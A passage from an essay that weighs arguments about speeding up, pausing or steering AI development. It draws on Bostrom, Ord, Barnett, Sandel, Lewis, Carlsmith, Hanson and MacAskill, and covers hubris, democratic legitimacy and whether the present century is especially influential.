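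In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply any policy, because nobody can simply choose when transformative AI arrives, and attempts to change the date have other effects. His analysis also leaves out future generations, and including them would make an enormous difference.

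### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom had reached almost the opposite conclusion 23 years earlier in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimated how many people could live around the stars in our part of the universe. If each of 10¹³ stars could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed.

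He argued that it is really an argument for safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, one per cent of it is ten million years, so a utilitarian who counts all possible future people equally should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

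The two papers answer different questions, so they don't contradict each other. The 2003 paper also says that a utilitarian who cares mainly about people who already exist or will exist anyway would have to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people now alive will die of old age first. The 2026 paper calculates that balance. If only people now alive count and AI would save them all, a year's delay has to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. If every possible future person counts, a reduction of less than a millionth of a point is enough. Most people's values probably lie somewhere between these extremes, and they can't work out where from a forecast about AI.

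Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, denies that the argument about future people applies to AI. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he notes that an asteroid could end civilisation, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. If those systems were conscious and lived well, a utilitarian who doesn't favour one species over another would have no reason to think that most of the future's value had been lost. He thinks the usual argument for delay therefore depends on an unstated preference for the human species. He still regards human extinction as a disaster for the people it kills, but he thinks faster development is in the interests of people alive today, because AI might cure ageing in time to save them.

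Barnett is right that the value of an AI civilisation needs an argument, but so does his own conclusion. When a reader objected that AI systems might have no moral value, Barnett replied that they might equally have more than humans, and that it is best to suspend judgement until there is better evidence. But suspending judgement doesn't make the two futures equally good. If replacing humanity would lose even a thousandth of the future's expected value, then by Bostrom's reckoning, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10,000 years. If replacement would add a thousandth, the same reckoning would favour it. Nobody knows whether replacement would lose or add value, so Barnett's argument is a reason for great uncertainty, not for hurrying.

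He also thinks that, for people who care only about those now alive, speeding AI up looks sensible if the risk of extinction is low (say, below 15 per cent), while delay would be rational if it is high (say, above 50 per cent). These thresholds leave out how much a delay would reduce the risk. At 15 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes about a twentieth of the risk, or 0.75 percentage points. Even at 60 per cent, it isn't worthwhile if researchers learn nothing from the extra year.

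### Arriving later or arriving somewhere else

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord presents a way to separate the effects of speed from those of a change of course. He imagines a graph of how well humanity is doing each year, from now until its end. The area under the line is the total value of the future. An "advancement" moves the whole line earlier, and a delay moves it later.

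The value of advancing progress depends on whether doing so also brings humanity's end closer. Let v₀ be the value of a year now, v₁ the value of a year at the end, and t the number of years by which progress is advanced. If humanity will end on a fixed date, for example when the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, the gain is roughly (v₁ − v₀) × t, because people skip t years at the present level and get t extra years at the final level. But if progress itself brings about the end, perhaps through a technology that destroys us soon after we invent it, the end also comes t years sooner, and the loss is about v₀ × t. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

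Suppose a year is worth 1 unit now and 100 units at the end. Moving all progress forward by a year gains 99 units if the end date is fixed, but loses 1 unit if the end also comes a year sooner. If the future lasts a million years and averages 50 units a year, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth 500,000 units. Only this last figure depends on how long the future lasts, which is why Bostrom's earlier paper gives so much more weight to safety than to speed.

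Ord doesn't claim to know which kind of end humanity faces, so he says he can't tell whether speeding up all progress is good or bad. That is a problem for accelerationists who point to the benefits of past technology, because progress can bring those benefits and also bring the end closer. It is equally a problem for anyone who thinks delay is good in itself. In his framework, delaying everything by a year has modest value at most. A delay can be worth far more if people use it to make a catastrophe less likely, or if they hold back dangerous technologies while protective ones continue.

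He also explains how replaceability limits what a person can change. If a discovery was going to happen anyway, whoever makes it first has only moved its date, even if the discovery transforms history. Farming began independently in at least five places, so the first farmers probably didn't decide whether humanity would farm. The phonetic alphabet seems to have appeared only once, so the people who devised it may have changed much more. If transformative AI is like farming, the laboratory that builds it first mainly affects when it arrives. The same is true of a campaign that only postpones it, unless the extra years change what people build or how safely they build it.

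## Is trying to shape the future a moral fault?

An effort to slow or steer AI could work, save many lives and still be wrong, if the people behind it had no right to choose for everyone else. A man who secretly puts blood pressure medicine in his neighbour's soup may add years to her life, but she can still complain that he had no right to make that choice for her. The charge of overreach is the same kind of complaint, so we can't answer it just by counting the lives saved.

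### From insult to mastery

In classical Athens, hubris was a crime against another person. Aristotle defined it in his *Rhetoric* as shaming someone for the pleasure of feeling superior, with nothing else to gain. When a rich enemy, Meidias, punched the orator Demosthenes in the theatre in 348 BC, Demosthenes accused him of hubris because Meidias had wanted to humiliate him in public. Poets also used the word for mortals who insulted the gods. In Aeschylus's *Persians*, the ghost of King Darius says that the Persian army is suffering for its hubris in burning Greek temples. He thinks his son Xerxes was out of his mind to try to chain the sea with a bridge of boats.

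Stories about inventors whose work ends in disaster belong to a different tradition, though people now tend to confuse the two. Zimmerman (2026), who co-founded an AI start-up, has collected such stories from many cultures and finds that they are mostly warnings about unintended consequences. In one, a craftsman builds a bronze bull for cooking people alive and becomes its first victim. In another, the Golem, a man of clay, protects the Jews of Prague and then runs out of control. The story of Icarus, the most famous of these, is a poor argument against restraint. People who ask AI companies to slow down sound more like his father Daedalus, who made the wings. Daedalus told Icarus to fly neither too high nor too low, followed his own advice and landed safely.

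By the Athenian definition, a law that limits AI would be hubris only if legislators passed it to humiliate people. The modern charge relies on a newer meaning, an excessive wish for mastery. The philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) developed this idea in *The Case Against Perfection*, which argues against genetic enhancement that might let parents choose a child's height or athletes buy stronger muscles. Most critics of enhancement worry about safety, fairness or the child's freedom, but Sandel thinks something would be wrong even if nobody suffered. He calls this "the hubris objection" in *What's Wrong with Enhancement*. In his view, athletes who take drugs are carrying the ethic of effort and will to its extreme more than they are avoiding effort, and they have lost any sense that talent is partly a gift. He thinks parents who design a child make the same mistake, because having children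 should teach people to welcome what they did not choose.

Some people who want to steer AI may have this fault if they can't bear a future containing anything they didn't plan. But the objection applies more directly to the people who build AI. A company that adjusts a model's character through months of training leaves less to chance than any parent could, while a campaigner who wants the company to wait isn't designing anything. Sandel also accepts medicine, which tries to restore health rather than perfect people. People who want to slow AI to prevent a catastrophe can say they are closer to the doctor than to the designing parent.

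A bad disposition doesn't make an action wrong, as the philosopher Frances Kamm argued against Sandel. A surgeon who chose her career because she loves power over life and death should still take out the appendix. Likewise, if a pause in AI development would be right, it would be right even if its leading supporters were arrogant.

Sandel's argument also poses a problem for anyone who wants to leave AI alone out of humility. He warns that new powers of choice bring new responsibilities. Once parents can test for a genetic condition, they become answerable for not testing. If governments can slow AI, then not slowing it is also a choice they have made.

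### Power over people not yet born

C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that what we call humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others. The owner of an aeroplane can carry passengers, refuse to carry them or bomb them. Contraception gives people now alive power over who will exist later. Lewis thought people usually overlook how this power extends across time. Each generation shapes the next, and if one ever learned to decide what its descendants would value, it would control every later generation. Only a small group within that generation would hold this power, so the conquest of nature would end in the rule of "a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

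Parents and teachers have always tried to shape children, but Lewis thought they had served a moral law that bound them too. He called this law the Tao and believed that all the great traditions recognised it. The planners he feared, whom he called the Conditioners, would regard morality as one more thing to manufacture. He compared teachers who served the Tao to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Having put themselves above every standard, the Conditioners would have only their own impulses to guide them.

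Lewis's Conditioners are more like the staff of a leading AI company than the supporters of a pause. A few hundred people can now decide how a model talks about right and wrong to hundreds of millions of users. Imposing a pause doesn't involve telling people what to value. But Lewis also counted withholding a technology as power over the people who go without it, so supporters of a pause aren't blameless by his standard. A cap on training might keep a cure from a patient in a country that had no say in the cap.

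In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how agents with different values should treat one another. He takes Lewis seriously because AI alignment research could put some living people in the Conditioners' position, but he thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is much too broad. If the Tao doesn't exist, a father who teaches his son to share counts as a tyrant too on Lewis's account, since he is moulding the boy to suit his own preferences. Small children have few settled values to respect, so somebody has to help form their values.

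Carlsmith also distinguishes creating someone from altering someone. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. You can divert it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and would be glad to exist. Creating Bob doesn't enslave him. He reasons and decides for himself, and foreseeing his decisions doesn't make him less free. Breaking into an existing Alice's house and rewiring her brain would be different.

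This reply is convincing against Lewis's claim that the more one generation influences the next, the less free the next must be, but it doesn't make all such influence acceptable. Carlsmith's own counterexample is a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Each copy would be glad to exist, but the arrangement would still look like tyranny. The distinction also doesn't clear today's AI companies of fault, because they adjust one network over and over until it behaves as they want, rather than choosing a finished mind from a menu. If the network developed wishes of its own along the way, and those wishes mattered morally, further training would be more like rewiring Alice.

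Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should stop trying to influence the future. If they did, the future's values would depend on accident, natural selection and whoever kept trying, and he sees no reason to prefer those in principle. As Carlsmith (2024) points out in a lecture, nature produced smallpox and people got rid of it. But he is wary of what he calls "deep atheism", the view that neither nature nor intelligence can be trusted to produce anything good unaided. Someone who holds this view can easily conclude that the only safe future is one they control.

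Carlsmith's remedy is to follow the rules people already use with neighbours whose values differ from their own. You may not take over a neighbour's garden because he spends his weekends there on a dull hobby, but you may stop him from torturing someone in it. By this standard, people could prevent an AI system from attacking anyone, but they would need a much better reason to make it want exactly what they want. Carlsmith admits he has no complete theory of which influences are acceptable. He joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on the character of its models, so he now has to answer the question in practice.

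### Descendants unlike us

The economist Robin Hanson thinks it is overreach to want to control our successors at all. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that people fear AI as they would an alien invasion, when AI systems will be our descendants. He defines "genes" broadly, as anything that shapes our behaviour and our descendants', and says that most of ours have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. In his view, developers are giving AI systems our humour, music, law and love of liberty, and these systems will pass them on. He compares people who want to hold AI back to someone who forbids space travel because the settlers might one day outnumber the people on Earth.

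In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson adds that our human descendants were never going to share our values. Cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to increase more than fifty-fold within about a century. At fifty times the present rate, a woman would see as much cultural change between the ages of 30 and 60 as would now take 1,500 years. Her grandchildren could seem as strange to her as she would have seemed to a Roman. Hanson asks why people tolerate this prospect but demand that AI systems obey them forever.

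Hanson doesn't share Land's delight in the end of humanity, and his question is a good one for anyone who wants to fix future values permanently. His argument from descent is weaker. He says natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, but that explains why people have these instincts without giving them a reason to treat machines as descendants. His definition of genes is also so broad that a conqueror who read a city's books before burning the city would count as its descendant.

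Even people who accept that AI systems are our children can want to wait before having them. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying, about AI systems whose welfare would matter, "I'm not ready to be a father". Couples who put off having a baby until they can look after it don't hate babies. And most parents would object if their children killed them, however well the children carried on the family's traditions. Two readers of Hanson's post made a similar point. One wrote that he welcomed new technology in general but feared that superhuman AI could end the human race, and the other thought Hanson had passed too quickly over everybody dying. Hanson replied that human descendants might also kill their elders if culture changed fast enough. That is possible, but it sounds more like a reason to worry about both than to stop worrying about AI.

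Carlsmith responds to Hanson's charge in another essay. He agrees that people should be wary of anyone who seeks extreme control, but he doesn't think this wariness shows that the danger is imaginary. His series opens with the story of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who lived gently among grizzly bears until one ate him.

### Turning the charge round

Many critics of the AI industry think the arrogant people are the ones building superhuman systems. The 2023 pause letter made this complaint, and O'Sullivan extends it to executives who say that nobody can stop progress. He writes that they mean "you can't stop us," and offers OpenAI as an example of how little holds them back. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. The dispute was about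 candour, so it doesn't prove the board would have lost a fight over safety, but it does show how weak the board was against the company's staff and largest investor.

Technologists can reply that inventors have never needed the public's permission to introduce something like the telephone. But the telephone didn't threaten people who declined to buy one. If the head of an AI company believes its work has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, then by his own estimate he is imposing an expected 164 million deaths on people he hasn't asked. Motorists also endanger strangers, but the risk is tiny, most of the people who bear it get something in return, and a legislature has set the rules. This criticism doesn't apply to an executive who sincerely thinks the risk is zero, though he may deserve criticism for overconfidence.

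The charge of hubris can also be made against people who say that the future is fixed. Anyone who claims to know what will exist in a century, whatever people do in the meantime, claims more knowledge than someone who wants the option of a pause. In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, the design theorist Benjamin Bratton sorts reactions to AI into denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance.

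He uses "bargaining" to mean the hope that legislation, ethics boards and citizens' assemblies can direct AI, and he mocks politicians who act as if they can steer the future. He thinks AI may transform or absorb governments before they can manage it. But he also says that nobody yet understands what AI is or what its effects will be. If so, nobody can be confident that policy will fail. Calling a belief a stage of grief may explain why people hold it, but the belief may still be true.

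These replies don't show that the people who want to slow or steer AI are free of hubris. A company and its regulator may both be arrogant. O'Sullivan himself criticises both sides, since he thinks that fear of superintelligence spread partly because rich donors paid for research on it and helped to place sympathisers in government. But the replies do show that the hubris charge doesn't in itself favour leaving AI alone, as people who make it usually assume, because a company that builds AI as fast as it can is also shaping everyone's future. Since both sides are open to the charge, it is more useful to compare what each would impose on others, who has agreed to it and whether anyone could undo it.

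### Is waiting more modest than choosing?

Slowing AI has an advantage over steering it towards a chosen end, because it makes fewer decisions for future people. Similarly, trustees who keep an estate in the bank until the heirs grow up decide less for them than trustees who spend it all on a vineyard. People who support a five-year pause needn't agree on what a good future looks like, and a later government can end the pause if it proves to be a mistake. By contrast, it may be impossible to recall a superintelligent system after its release.

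But waiting can also harm people. An heir who needed the money for an operation at fifteen has good reason to resent the cautious trustees, and people who die during a pause can't benefit from anything that comes after it. A pause also needs enforcement, and regulators may abuse their powers or keep them too long. A permanent pause would no longer keep choices open. It would decide the future for everyone who will ever live, which is as large a decision as building superintelligence, although a later generation would have a better chance of reversing it.

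Steering can be modest too. A tax that stops favouring machines over workers decides much less about the future than a plan to give every AI system the same moral code. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann on whether humanity could survive its own technology. Von Neumann thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance. He put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", and in patience, flexibility and intelligence. Someone can steer in this way without thinking he has mastered the future. The approach is less reassuring if one of the decisions is large and people get only one attempt at it.

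How presumptuous a measure is therefore depends more on how much it settles, and for how long, than on whether it slows or steers AI. Amodei's proposed wait between models settles very little, but a ban that lasts until scientists agree superintelligence is safe could settle a great deal.

### Who could legitimately decide?

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence also suggests this, although the institute campaigns for slower development.

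These figures make it hard to describe slowing AI as something a small elite wants to impose on an unwilling public. In the United States, only a small minority wants maximum speed. But respondents didn't have to give anything up, and the questions didn't mention what delay might sacrifice. Support might fall if Gallup asked whether people would accept a later cure for dementia in exchange for slower AI, and it might rise if Gallup mentioned extinction. Majority support for slower development in general also isn't a mandate for MIRI's treaty or any other particular plan.

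Hanson would give such polls little weight. He thinks people have always feared change and would have voted against most of the changes that made the modern world if they had seen them coming. He suspects that progress has depended partly on the public's ignorance of where it was heading. He may be right about the history, but this is an awkward position for someone who accuses others of overreach, because it permits a few inventors to remake everybody's life if the public doesn't notice in time. A majority has the right to decide whether to build nuclear power plants even if its view of nuclear power is wrong.

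Majorities have limits as well. They have no right to silence a minority, and a national majority can't speak for foreigners. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would bind billions of people who took no part in it, and so would a superintelligent system built in California. Neither course can have everybody's consent, so requiring unanimous agreement gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

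A legislature that people can vote out has a better claim to decide than a company's board or a foundation's donors, and a treaty that other countries can join and amend has a better claim than one that two powers dictate. It also helps if the rules expire unless renewed, since this gives people who change their minds a chance to say so. Future generations still get no vote. Carlsmith notes that even a fair and democratic decision by the whole world would involve very few people compared with all those who might later live with it. He therefore wants humanity to become much wiser before it makes any choice it can't reverse.

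### Is our own time so important?

Efforts to shape the future may also reflect an arrogant belief that our own generation matters most. The philosopher William MacAskill questioned this belief in a 2019 essay, "Are we living at the most influential time in history?" He measured a period's influence by how much good people who want to benefit the distant future could do by spending an extra unit of resources then. If civilisation lasts for a million centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is ours is one in a million. He thought that only very strong evidence could overcome such odds, and that people are prone to misjudge their own importance. He also observed that knowledge has grown over time, so later generations may know better what to do.

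Toby Ord and others replied that the centuries aren't equally likely to be the most influential. If people destroy themselves or lock in their values early on, later centuries will have little left to decide, so the most influential time is more likely to come near the beginning. Laplace's rule of succession shows how much this can matter. If an event could have happened in any of the last n periods but hasn't, and we know nothing else about how likely it is, the rule puts its chance of happening in the next period at 1/(n + 2). People have farmed for roughly 100 centuries without reaching a decisive turning point of this kind, so the chance for the coming century is about 1 in 102, some 10,000 times higher than one in a million. If the count starts instead with the first humans, about 3,000 centuries ago, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 3,000.

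Karnofsky gives a different reason to think we live in an unusual period. If the world economy kept growing by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years, it would grow to about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, a multiple larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at the present rate can therefore last for only a small part of a long history, and we are living in that part. This shows that our time is unusual, but not that it is influential.

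MacAskill's doubt weakens grand claims on every side of the AI debate. An accelerationist who says that AI is the most important invention in history also places himself at the centre of events. People who want to slow AI depend on such claims less than they may think. Their argument requires AI to be dangerous and delay to help, but it doesn't require this century to be the most important one. If later generations will be wiser and more influential, that is a reason to leave important decisions to them and to keep options open rather than steer towards a chosen end.

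MacAskill now treats AI as urgent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that people should prepare beforehand because some decisions will come too quickly to leave until then.
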